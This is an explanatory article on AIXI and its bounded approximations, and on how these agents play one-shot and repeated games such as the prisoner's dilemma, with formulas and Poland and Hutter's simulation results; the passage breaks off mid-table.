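# How bounded approximations of AIXI play one-shot and repeated games

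## What are AIXI, its bounded approximations and the games they are given?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It starts by assuming only that some computer program could generate the world it acts in, and it chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and gave a compact account in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's beliefs.

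No computer can run AIXI, so researchers study bounded approximations, which are computable agents that follow AIXI's definition in outline but limit the running time, program length, search depth or range of hypotheses. How such agents treat one another is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. How an agent plays depends largely on how its model represents the other player, which depends in turn on how the designer simplified AIXI to make it computable.

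### The loop and the formula

In each cycle, an agent performs an action and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Each action and percept may depend on the whole history so far. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes). The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes percepts on another. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. An agent of this kind is dualistic because its computation lies outside the world it models, and only actions and percepts pass between the two.

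Suppose that the agent knew the probability of every percept after every history. Finding the best action would then be a matter of search. AIXI carries out the same search without the knowledge, and puts a weighted mixture of all computable environments in place of the true probabilities. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action at time $t$ as

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

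Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The agent looks $m$ steps beyond the present one, so its horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward, is $m+1$.

The sum on the far right represents the agent's beliefs. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the world. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints a series of percepts. The sum includes $q$ only if those percepts match everything the agent has observed and the future under consideration. The weight of $q$, $2^{-\ell(q)}$, is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a 20-bit program weighs 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The agent has no separate learning rule, because any program whose output differs from the actual percepts is permanently excluded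 from the sum. The programs in the formula are deterministic, but Veness and colleagues point out that a mixture of probabilistic environments yields the same agent. Each environment $\rho$ then has the weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes $\rho$. This universal mixture, ξ, gives the probability of percepts given the agent's actions, but assigns no probability to the actions themselves.

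The alternating maxima and sums to the left represent the planning. With a horizon of two steps, the agent works backwards. For each action it could take now, and each percept that could follow, it finds the second action with the highest expected reward. It then averages those best results over the possible first percepts, using the probabilities from ξ, and takes the first action with the highest average. This procedure, called expectimax, averages over the percepts the environment could produce and maximises over the agent's own actions. The agent may choose an action that earns no immediate reward, either because it leads to better rewards later or because its result would be informative.

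The theory's firmest guarantee is good prediction. If a computable environment $\mu$ generates the percepts, the expected squared errors of ξ's forecasts, summed over all time, are at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or about 69 for an environment that takes 100 bits to describe. But the bound covers only forecasts for the actions the agent takes. Hutter observes that these can be accurate while forecasts for the alternatives are not, and that choosing well requires both. He also constructs a case in which no learner can be sure of doing well. The first action leads irrevocably either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to "hell", with a reward of 0, and nothing beforehand indicates which action leads where. An opponent who never forgives a first betrayal poses a similar risk.

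### Why no computer can run it

Computing the inner sum exactly requires determining which of infinitely many programs will ever print the required percepts. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt. A machine can still run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints the required percepts. The total approaches ξ from below, but the machine can never calculate how much is still missing.

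Hutter concluded that AIXI's action could at least be approximated, in the sense that some algorithm would print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, qualified this conclusion by identifying two obstacles. The first is ties. Either of two equally valuable actions would do, but it is hard to establish that their values are exactly equal from ever-improving estimates. The second arises with an infinite horizon, because Hutter's original definition of value counted only futures in which the percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter proved that, for some choices of the universal machine, no algorithm produces guesses that converge on the actions of this infinite-horizon AIXI. They also showed that such an algorithm does exist for an agent that defines value step by step and accepts any action within a small margin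 ε of the best. No algorithm can tell when the guesses have become good enough, so this agent is still uncomputable, as is exact AIXI with a finite horizon.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to several agents, repeats that a computer can approach the mixture from below but that the agent that plans with it is harder to compute. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), brute-force approximations would need computing power that grows very rapidly to achieve only linear gains on the Legg–Hutter score. This score averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, and AIXI maximises it by definition.

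### Three bounded approximations

A designer can bound AIXI by limiting the policies it considers or its hypotheses about the environment. AIXItl limits the policies, which are programs that turn histories into actions. MC-AIXI-CTW and AIξ with a small hypothesis class limit the hypotheses. If the opponent's strategy is missing from an agent's hypothesis class, the agent gives that strategy no weight, whatever the evidence.

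AIξ is the easiest to describe. The designer lists some environments $\rho_1, \rho_2, \ldots$, gives each a starting weight $w_\rho$, and has the agent plan with the weighted average

$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho} w_\rho\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ and $a_{1:n}$ are the first $n$ percepts and actions. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (Hutter's 2007 text keeps the label AIξ for AIXI itself and writes ζ for a general mixture.) If the true environment is in the class with starting weight $w$, the total squared prediction error is at most $\ln(1/w)$. If it is not, the bound grows by a term that measures how far the nearest hypothesis is from the truth, and that term can increase without limit as the game goes on.

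Hutter considered the obvious class, every environment that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute within $t$ steps, and found it unsatisfactory. With $|A|$ possible actions, $|E|$ possible percepts and a horizon of $h$, each decision takes time of the order $(|A|\cdot|E|)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$, and the resulting agent only matches agents that search by brute force. He notes that a brute-force searcher with a reasonable time limit plays chess very poorly.

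His alternative, AIXItl, leaves the beliefs alone and searches among ready-made policies. The yardstick is the value of a policy $p$ under the full mixture,

$$V^{p\xi}=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq},$$

where $q$ runs over all environment programs consistent with the history and $V^{pq}$ is the reward that $p$ would collect from $q$ up to the horizon. The limits $l$ and $t$ apply to $p$. Nothing in the sum limits the length or the running time of $q$, so an opponent far more complicated than any program AIXItl runs still contributes to the value by which Hutter judges those programs.

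AIXItl cannot compute this value, so every candidate program has to supply an estimate. In each cycle the program prints an action and a number $w$. If AIXItl simply took the action with the highest $w$, a worthless program could get its action chosen by printing an enormous number. Hutter therefore admits only programs that can be proved, in a fixed system of formal logic, never to print a $w$ above their true value under ξ, in any cycle and after any history. He calls such a program a valid approximation. Estimates that are too low satisfy this rule, and they are easy to produce. Since AIXItl requires rewards that are never negative, a program can add up the contributions of a few environments, and the total will not exceed the whole sum.

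1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl generates every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether it encodes a proof that some program is a valid approximation. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. It discards those longer than $l$ bits.
3. It sets a time limit for the rest. If a program has not printed an action and an estimate within $t$ steps, AIXItl enters an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action for that cycle.
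4. In each cycle it runs every remaining program on the history so far.
5. It performs the action that came with the highest $w$, receives the next percept and goes back to step 4.

The search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ time, and each cycle takes on the order of $2^l\cdot t$. With programs of only 100 bits, the factor $2^l$ exceeds $10^{30}$. By Hutter's theorem, no program within the limits on length, time and proof can justify a higher estimate than AIXItl does. This doesn't guarantee the best play, because AIXItl passes over an excellent program whose value is hard to prove in favour of a mediocre one with a higher proved estimate. The leading program can also change from one cycle to the next, so each program must be able to continue from a situation that others created. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, and he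 expects switching to cause trouble in the middle of a game but little between games.

MC-AIXI-CTW, by Veness and colleagues, runs on ordinary computers. It replaces both halves of the formula. For learning, it encodes actions and percepts as bits and predicts the percept bits with prediction suffix trees. The agent follows a tree backwards from the most recent bit until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. A small tree might give 0.1 after a 1, 0.3 after a 1 followed by a 0, and 0.5 after two 0s. If the agent has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones at a leaf, it estimates that probability as $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so three ones and no zeros give 0.875.

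The agent averages over all trees up to a depth $D$ instead of choosing one, using an algorithm called context tree weighting (the CTW in the name). Each tree's weight halves with every extra bit needed to write the tree down, so simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI. Computing this average directly would take time of the order $2^{2^D}$, but context tree weighting takes time proportional to $D$ for each bit. Before predicting a percept, the agent adds the action it has just chosen to the context, so its forecast of an opponent's move can depend on its own current move. The trees can represent every process in which the next bit depends on at most the last $D$ bits, but not an opponent whose moves depend on a running count of all past betrayals.

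Exact expectimax planning would again take time that grows exponentially with the horizon, so MC-AIXI-CTW samples futures instead, using a method called ρUCT. The method builds a search tree from the present history by simulating one future per run. Each run follows the tree to its edge, adds a node, continues with random actions up to the horizon, and averages the total reward into every node it passed through. Within the tree, the run picks the action with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for actions that earlier runs have seldom tried. As the number of runs grows, the estimates converge on the expectimax values of the learned model. The agent can stop at any time and take the action with the best estimate.

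### The prisoner's dilemma

All of these agents treat another player as part of the environment. The percept contains the other player's move and the agent's own payoff, and nothing in the mixture identifies the source of those moves as having goals. Hutter notes that game theory differs in this respect, because it assumes the second player tries to maximise its own utility. This difference matters little in games of pure conflict. He shows that an agent that knows it faces a perfect chess player will also play perfectly, and he expects AIXI to discover and exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect one.

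The prisoner's dilemma mixes conflict with common interest. In the traditional story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or inform on the other (defect). Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. In the loop of action and percept the agent moves first, but hiding its move until the opponent has moved is equivalent to having both choose simultaneously. Each pair of payoffs below lists the agent's first and the opponent's second.

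| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

One action dominates another if it earns more whatever the other player does. Defection dominates cooperation here because it earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Its expected advantage is therefore 1 for any probability of cooperation that the agent assigns to its opponent, as long as that probability is the same for both of the agent's own moves.

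A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium because any player who cooperates could gain 1 by defecting. The dilemma is that both players would prefer 3 each to 1 each. The concept relies on the assumption that players choose their best replies without error. Hutter objects that this leaves out limited rationality, and that a player who notices an opponent's mistakes can often do better by departing from the equilibrium strategy.

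So far the two players have met for a single round, which is called one-shot play. In repeated play they meet many times, and each learns after every round what the other did. A strategy is then a rule that names a move for every possible history, and a move that loses a point in one round may make up for it by changing what the opponent does later. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 points each over ten rounds. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses only the first round and finishes with 9 points to the defector's 13. The defector would have scored 30 by cooperating throughout. Players who take turns exploiting each other alternate between 4 and 0 points, so they average 2 a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

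Repetition also gives a learner evidence about its opponent. Take an AIξ agent with two equally weighted hypotheses: the opponent plays tit for tat, or the opponent tosses a fair coin in every round. Each round in which the opponent does what tit for tat would do doubles the odds in favour of tit for tat, so after five such rounds the odds are 32 to 1. Poland and Hutter, in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, chose repeated games with two moves per player to study universal learners for similar reasons. The games are simple enough for a learner with a restricted class to make progress, but the opponent reacts, and the learner has to act to find out how.

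### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

The argument from dominance holds the opponent's move fixed while the agent's move varies. Philosophers disagree about when that is legitimate, and their standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends the act whose effects are expected to be best. It favours taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking both brings $1,000 more in either case. Evidential decision theory recommends the act whose expected outcome is best when the act itself is treated as evidence. It favours taking only the closed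 box if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, because an agent who does so can expect $990,000, while one who takes both can expect $11,000. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure when the opponent can predict the agent's move or runs the same program. Defection still scores one point more against either move, but cooperation is now evidence that the opponent cooperates too.

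## Why would a reward maximiser cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma?

An agent derived from AIXI chooses whatever it expects to earn the most points, given its beliefs about how its environment, including its opponent, will respond. It does not value cooperation in itself. Defecting earns one more point in the present round, so the agent cooperates only when it expects that defecting now would lose it more than one point later.

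The opponent's cooperation adds 3 points to the agent's reward in any round, whichever move the agent makes. Whether defecting increases the agent's total reward therefore depends on how much future cooperation the agent would lose by it.

### A known tit-for-tat opponent

Suppose the agent knows that its opponent plays tit for tat and is about to cooperate. With one round left, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3, so the agent defects. With two rounds left, it has four plans.

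| Agent's plan | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cooperate twice | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect twice | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In longer games too, any defection before the last round gains the agent 1 point but makes the opponent defect in the next round, which loses the agent 3. With $n$ rounds left, the agent gets the best total, $3n+1$, by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. Over ten rounds that is 31 points, one more than for cooperating throughout. If the opponent is about to defect because the agent has just done so, the best total is $3n-2$. With at least two rounds left, the agent should then cooperate at once, taking 0 instead of 1 so that the opponent cooperates in the next round.

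Game theorists predict defection in every round when both players are rational and both know which round is the last. Each will defect in that round whatever happens before it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same holds for every earlier round. This argument doesn't apply to an opponent playing tit for tat, because that strategy's moves don't depend on when the game ends. An agent that believed its opponent was reasoning backwards from the last round would defect from the start.

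### How far ahead the agent looks

Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in his model. An agent with a fixed and known lifetime behaves as in the calculation above. A program with limited search depth may instead use a moving window. In each round it plans the next $h$ rounds, makes the first move of the plan, and then plans again. Against a known tit-for-tat player, an agent with a one-round window always defects, and an agent with any longer window always cooperates. Its plans still end with a defection, but it never carries that defection out because the window moves forward one round each time.

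A moving window can also make an agent inconsistent, since a sequence of moves that looked worthwhile in one round may not look worthwhile in the next. Poland and Hutter therefore tried an "almost consistent" horizon, which starts at a depth of eight, shrinks by one each round down to two, and then returns to eight. They didn't let it shrink to one, because the agent would then have maximised only that round's reward and could have ended a run of cooperation.

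Learners that do not plan have the same difficulty. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) considers a program that chooses between two advisers, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. If the program compares their results one round at a time, the defector always looks better, even against tit for tat. The paper's remedy is to let the chosen adviser play for longer and longer periods before judging the result.

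Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. The agent multiplies a reward $k$ rounds ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. One reason to do so, which Hutter gives, is that the agent may survive each round only with probability $\gamma$. Against a tit-for-tat player that is about to cooperate, three simple policies are worth

$$\underbrace{\frac{3}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{always cooperate}}\qquad \underbrace{4+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{always defect}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{4}{1-\gamma^2}}_{\text{defect, cooperate, defect, \ldots}}$$

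Steady cooperation beats steady defection when $3>4-3\gamma$, and it beats alternation when $3(1+\gamma)>4$. Both conditions reduce to $\gamma>1/3$ because every defection gains 1 point now and loses 3 points in the next round, which are worth $3\gamma$ now. Above this threshold, no other pattern of moves does better than steady cooperation either. This requires little patience. If $\gamma$ is the probability that the agent survives each round, an agent with $\gamma=1/3$ can expect to play only one and a half rounds. The threshold is this low because tit for tat always retaliates immediately. If the opponent retaliated late or only sometimes, the agent would need a higher $\gamma$ for cooperation to be the better choice.

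An agent with no horizon and no discount can postpone its reward forever, even though it might seem the most cooperative kind of agent. Hutter gives the example of an agent that earns nothing while it works but can take $l$ days of rewarding holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ days of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The best period of work grows with the agent's lifetime, so an immortal agent never takes its holiday and collects nothing. An opponent could likewise keep such an agent waiting by promising ever longer periods of cooperation in return for ever more patience.

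### When the agent does not know its opponent

Uncertainty gives the agent a second reason to cooperate, which is to learn how its opponent responds. Suppose both players have defected so far, and the agent considers two hypotheses. With probability $p$, the opponent is a copier, which opened with a defection and has since repeated the agent's previous move. Otherwise, it always defects. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that the opponent will keep defecting if the agent does, so the agent cannot tell them apart by continuing to defect.

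A single cooperative move will separate them. The agent cooperates once, defects in the next round while it waits for the reply, and then knows which opponent it has. With $n\ge 3$ rounds left, this test leads to a total of $n-1$ points against a permanent defector and $3n-4$ against a copier, while defecting throughout earns $n$ against either. The expected totals are therefore

$$\text{test: } (n-1)+p\,(2n-3)\qquad\qquad \text{no test: } n,$$

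and the test is worth its cost when $p>1/(2n-3)$. With four rounds left, $p$ must exceed 1/5. With ten, anything above 1/17 will do.

An agent that gives the copier a probability of 1/10 will thus run the test if it looks seven rounds ahead, but not if it looks only six ahead. If it always looks six rounds ahead, it defects, sees the defection that both hypotheses predicted, still gives the copier 1/10, and defects again. It can repeat this indefinitely, earning 1 point a round even if the opponent is a copier and mutual cooperation would have earned it 3.

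The planner finds the value of such a test without a special rule for exploring, because its beliefs change along the branches of its search tree. Poland and Hutter point out that methods which ignore this change become greedy and need exploration added by hand, such as an occasional random move. But the planner must search deeply to find the value. If the opponent rewards only a run of $n$ cooperative moves, the agent's prior probability that the run will succeed shrinks exponentially with $n$. The part of the tree beyond the run must then be exponentially large to contain enough reward to offset that low probability. This is why Poland and Hutter's simulated agent, which soon cooperated with tit for tat, failed against a more demanding version of it.

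### Hutter's analysis of strategic games

Hutter's detailed analysis of games covers those like chess, not the prisoner's dilemma. In these games, the players take turns, there is no element of chance, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent gets no reward until the end, when it learns only whether it has won, lost or drawn. Its opponent plays minimax, always picking the move that leaves the agent worst off, assuming the agent will reply as well as it can.

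If an agent knows that its opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, its optimal play is minimax, provided that its horizon reaches the end of the game. Expectimax averages over the opponent's possible replies, but this agent is certain of the reply, so the average has only one term, the worst case. The calculation then alternates between the agent's best move and the opponent's worst reply, as in minimax. Hutter's 2004 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains the formal proof.

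AIXI doesn't know the rules or the opponent, so it has to learn both from rewards, and a single game gives it too little information, too late to use. Hutter therefore considers a long series of games. He expects AIXI to lose at first and to learn which moves are illegal, if an illegal move ends the game with a loss. It would then learn which positions lead to defeat and take longer to lose. Eventually it would win some games by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent brings a reward, and from then on it would play minimax. Hutter describes this account as informal and thinks quantitative results would be difficult to obtain, because general game playing is nearly as hard as general intelligence.

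In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who guards against the worst case defects in every round, because defection guarantees at least 1 point and cooperation guarantees nothing. Against tit for tat, this earns 2 points a round less than mutual cooperation would. The best strategy therefore depends on the opponent. Hutter's minimax opponent follows a fixed rule that the agent can learn. He mentions that a second agent of the same type could be the opponent, but chooses the minimax player for simplicity. His analysis doesn't cover an opponent that is also learning and changes its rule in response to the agent's behaviour.

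### The self-optimising theorem and opponents who never forgive

For opponents that do follow a fixed rule, there is a general result. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every one of them, its average reward approaches the best average that an agent who knew the environment could obtain. In 2002 Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, then AIξ with that class is self-optimising too. Write $V_\nu^{p}(m)$ for the expected total reward of policy $p$ over $m$ rounds in environment $\nu$, and $V_\nu^{*}(m)$ for the best possible total. If some $\tilde p$ satisfies

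$$\frac{V_\nu^{*}(m)-V_\nu^{\tilde p}(m)}{m}\;\longrightarrow\;0\quad\text{for every }\nu\text{ in the class},$$

then the same holds for the AIξ policy in the true environment $\mu$, whichever member of the class that is.

The proof uses the fact that AIξ maximises the weighted average of its rewards over the class, so its weighted average shortfall is no greater than that of $\tilde p$. Since no shortfall can be negative, AIξ's shortfall in $\mu$ alone is at most the weighted average shortfall of $\tilde p$ divided by $w_\mu$, the starting weight of $\mu$. If that weight is 1/100, AIξ's shortfall in $\mu$ may be up to 100 times the weighted average for $\tilde p$, but it still shrinks to zero if that average does.

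Tit for tat is an ergodic Markov decision process, a class of environments that meets the condition. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the current action and the last percept, and some policy visits every state repeatedly. Hutter's proof uses a policy that plays at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ rounds, estimates how the environment responds, and then plays the best reply to that estimate. In a game of 1,000 rounds, this is about 100 random moves.

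This version of the theorem concerns a series of agents with longer and longer preset lifetimes. For a single agent that discounts the future, Hutter's result for ergodic processes requires the agent's patience to grow without limit, so that the ratio of each round's weight to the previous round's approaches 1. Giving round $k$ the weight $1/k^2$ is enough. Such an agent would defect against a known tit-for-tat player in the first round, when the next round counts for only a quarter as much, and cooperate from the second round on, when the ratio is at least 4/9. A constant discount factor, however close to 1, is not enough. A factor just above 1/3 would lead the agent to cooperate with an opponent it has identified, but no constant factor makes it worthwhile to run every test the agent might need to identify an opponent.

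A hundred random moves do no lasting harm against tit for tat, but if the opponent cooperates only until the agent first defects, a single defection among those moves makes it defect for the rest of the game. This unforgiving opponent alone does not violate the theorem's condition, because constant cooperation is optimal against it. The condition fails when the class also contains an opponent who always cooperates. The two opponents behave identically until the agent first defects. A policy that never defects averages 3 against the unconditional cooperator, where the best possible average is 4, while a policy that ever defects averages at most 1 in the long run against the unforgiving opponent. No policy achieves the best long-run average against both, so the theorem does not apply.

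AIξ's choice depends on the probability $q$ it gives the unforgiving player. With $m\ge2$ rounds left, defecting from now on has an expected total reward of $4m-3q(m-1)$, and waiting until the last round to defect has one of $3m+1$. AIξ therefore defects at once if $q<1/3$, however long the game. With $q=1/4$ this is the right decision given its beliefs, but it has a one in four chance of permanently losing the opponent's cooperation.

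Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, give a condition for an opponent to be forgiving enough. An agent that has made $k$ bad moves must be able, once it knows the environment, to catch up with one that has played perfectly from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than $k$. They proved that every countable class of such environments has a self-optimising policy, judged by long-run average reward. Tit for tat easily meets the condition, because the loss is at most 3 points after any number of defections. An opponent who demanded $\sqrt{k}$ cooperative moves after $k$ defections, such as 10 after 100, would also meet it.

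An opponent that demands $k$ cooperative moves after $k$ defections would fail the test, even though it eventually forgives. For classes of environments where recovery is always possible but may be slow, Ryabko and Hutter guarantee only that some policy's average reward keeps returning close to the best level, though it may not stay there. They also construct a class in which recovery takes about as long as the mistakes did, and show that no policy is self-optimising for it.

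Where some mistakes are irreversible, the fallback is the average reward an agent can still secure no matter what moves came before. Against an opponent who never forgives, that is 1 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection.

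## What did approximations of AIXI do when they were run in repeated games?

In 2005, Poland and Hutter ran an AIξ agent in five repeated games against scripted opponents, a rival learner and a second AIξ agent. These simulations are still the most direct evidence of how an approximation of AIXI plays the prisoner's dilemma. The theorems on self-optimising policies concern agents that plan as far ahead as their task requires, but programs on real computers have to stop much sooner. This agent searched at most eight rounds ahead in most runs and nine in a few.

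### The two learners

Every opponent in this agent's hypothesis class remembers only the previous round, and none can react to the agent's current move. Such an opponent's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each pair of moves the players may just have made. The agent starts with all values equally likely and learns by counting. If a pair of moves has led the opponent to cooperate $N_C$ times and to defect $N_D$ times, the agent expects cooperation next time with probability

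$$\frac{N_C+1}{N_C+N_D+2}.$$

Each estimate starts at 1/2 and reaches 5/6 after four cooperative responses out of four. The agent learns the four numbers separately, so seeing how an opponent behaves after mutual cooperation doesn't change its estimate of how that opponent behaves after mutual defection.

The class includes tit for tat, constant defection, a player who tosses a coin, and an opponent who never forgives a defection. A uniform prior over a continuum of strategies gives that exact unforgiving strategy zero weight, and Poland and Hutter point out that a version of the self-optimising theorem therefore holds for the agent with unlimited planning. Opponents who remember more than one round are outside the class, but a member of the class can imitate them on average. For example, an opponent who answers a cooperative move with cooperation half of the time takes an average of two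 such moves to win over, the same number as an opponent who always demands exactly two.

Poland and Hutter chose a class this small so that brute-force search could handle it, and they expected its behaviour to be a good indication of how a truly universal learner would act. The simulations cannot confirm this, because AIXI's own mixture includes opponents who count and opponents who learn, and four fixed probabilities can't describe either kind.

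The agent also had to learn its payoffs, which always lay between 0 and 4. Poland and Hutter also let it consider the possibility that an outcome it had not yet seen would have a payoff of 16. No game had such a payoff, but the possibility made the agent try unfamiliar moves. Without it, an agent with acceptable early results would have explored only if it had searched much deeper.

The rival learner, FoE (short for "follow or explore"), chooses among ready-made strategies, called experts, by judging their results, without modeling its opponent. In these games, its experts were all 16 deterministic rules that pick a move based on both players' moves in the previous round, including tit for tat, constant cooperation and constant defection. FoE plays in blocks of rounds.

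1. It decides at random whether to follow or to explore. The chance of exploring falls slowly, to about one in eight by the end of a game of 20,000 rounds.
2. If it follows, it takes the expert with the best record, after adding a random amount to each record so that an opponent cannot be sure which expert will come next. If it explores, it picks any of the 16 with equal probability.
3. The chosen expert plays the whole block. Blocks grow from one round to about seven over 20,000 rounds.
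4. FoE divides the expert's result by the probability of having chosen that expert, to correct for how seldom it tries some of them, and updates the record.

Poland and Hutter proved that FoE's average result approaches what the best expert could achieve from the same position, whatever the opponent does. AIξ has no such guarantee against opponents outside its class. In exchange, FoE learns slowly, since the bound on its shortfall shrinks as $T^{-1/10}$ after $T$ rounds. At that rate, cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. A refined analysis brings the rate close to $T^{-1/3}$, which reduces that factor to about a thousand.

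AIξ's own games lasted 100 rounds, and games involving FoE lasted 20,000. When a player made random choices, Poland and Hutter repeated the game ten times and usually reported the average.

### Results in the five games

Three of the games offer a choice between cooperating and defecting, and differ only in their payoffs. The table gives the agent's points.

| | Both cooperate | Only the opponent defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
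|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, AIξ soon settled on defecting every round against a player who moved at random, which is the best reply to an opponent who ignores the agent's behaviour. With tit for tat, it began to cooperate after a few exploratory moves, as a planner that knew the opponent's strategy would. It also learned to cooperate with a harsher version that opens with defection and cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. It failed to learn to cooperate with a version that demands three in a row, and both players kept defecting.

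FoE took far longer, but it learned to cooperate even with the version that demands three moves and with harder versions. It did worse against opponents that were also learning. Two FoE players usually ended up defecting against each other, as did FoE and AIξ, although they sometimes learned to cooperate after certain combinations of moves.

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or chase rabbits alone. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both, so neither gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but each risks being the only one to hunt the stag. AIξ with a search depth of eight did not learn to cooperate with the opponent who demands two cooperative moves, even though the game seems easier than the prisoner's dilemma. With a depth of nine it did, but it still failed when the opponent demanded three. FoE learned to cooperate in both cases. AIξ and FoE reached mutual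 cooperation in almost half of their runs together, and two FoE players did about as well.

In Chicken, a player gains by holding out while the other gives in. Poland and Hutter give the example of two co-authors who each hope the other will write the paper. If neither does, both get nothing. Their combined score is highest when they take turns, which gives each an average of 2.5 points, but each would prefer to defect every time while the other cooperates. AIξ quickly adapted to an opponent who alternated between the two moves. It also beat a stubborn opponent who gave in after two defections in a row. Against one who gave in only after three, AIξ gave in first and cooperated from then on, earning 1 point a round while the opponent earned 4.

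FoE outlasted that stubborn opponent but usually lost to AIξ. FoE's early moves are close to random, so AIξ soon learned that defecting brought it more reward, and FoE could then do no better than cooperate. In a minority of runs, FoE happened to defect often enough at the start that AIξ ended up cooperating while FoE defected.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the theatre and the other the pub. Each gets 4 points for meeting at their preferred place, 2 for meeting at the other and nothing for failing to meet. AIξ and FoE both adapted to a partner who alternated. AIξ always imposed its preference on FoE. It gave in to a stubborn partner who would change venue only after the agent had insisted three times, but FoE did not.

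Matching Pennies is the only one of the five games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 4 points if the coins match, and the second wins 4 if they differ. The safe strategy is to choose at random. Both learners exploited an opponent that alternated between heads and tails, and AIξ won a few points against FoE early on before the match evened out.

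AIξ's speed helped it against FoE, while FoE's thoroughness helped it against stubborn opponents. Poland and Hutter conclude that the better long-term strategy may depend on the adversary. They wrote the opponents' scripts themselves, so the number of wins on each side is weak evidence of how either learner would do against opponents in general.

### Why exploration needs so much search

AIξ failed whenever it had to make the same unrewarding move several times before the opponent changed its behaviour. A simplified calculation shows how quickly the search depth that such a run requires grows with its length. Suppose a run of $n$ moves is necessary, and the agent gives it a probability of $2^{-n}$ of succeeding. Each move in the run costs $c$ points compared with carrying on as before, and success brings $g$ extra points in every later round. With a horizon of $h$ rounds, the run is worth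 trying if

$$2^{-n}\,g\,(h-n)>n\,c,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad h>n+\frac{c}{g}\,n\,2^{n}.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a defector scores 1 point less than if it had defected, but once both players cooperate, each scores 2 points more per round than under mutual defection. In Stag Hunt the later gain is the same, but each attempt to cooperate loses 2 points because mutual defection scores higher than in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the horizon required by the formula in each game, rounded to whole rounds, beside the simulated result.

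| | $c$ | $g$ | Run of two | Run of three | AIξ at depth eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 6 | 15 | Managed two but not three |
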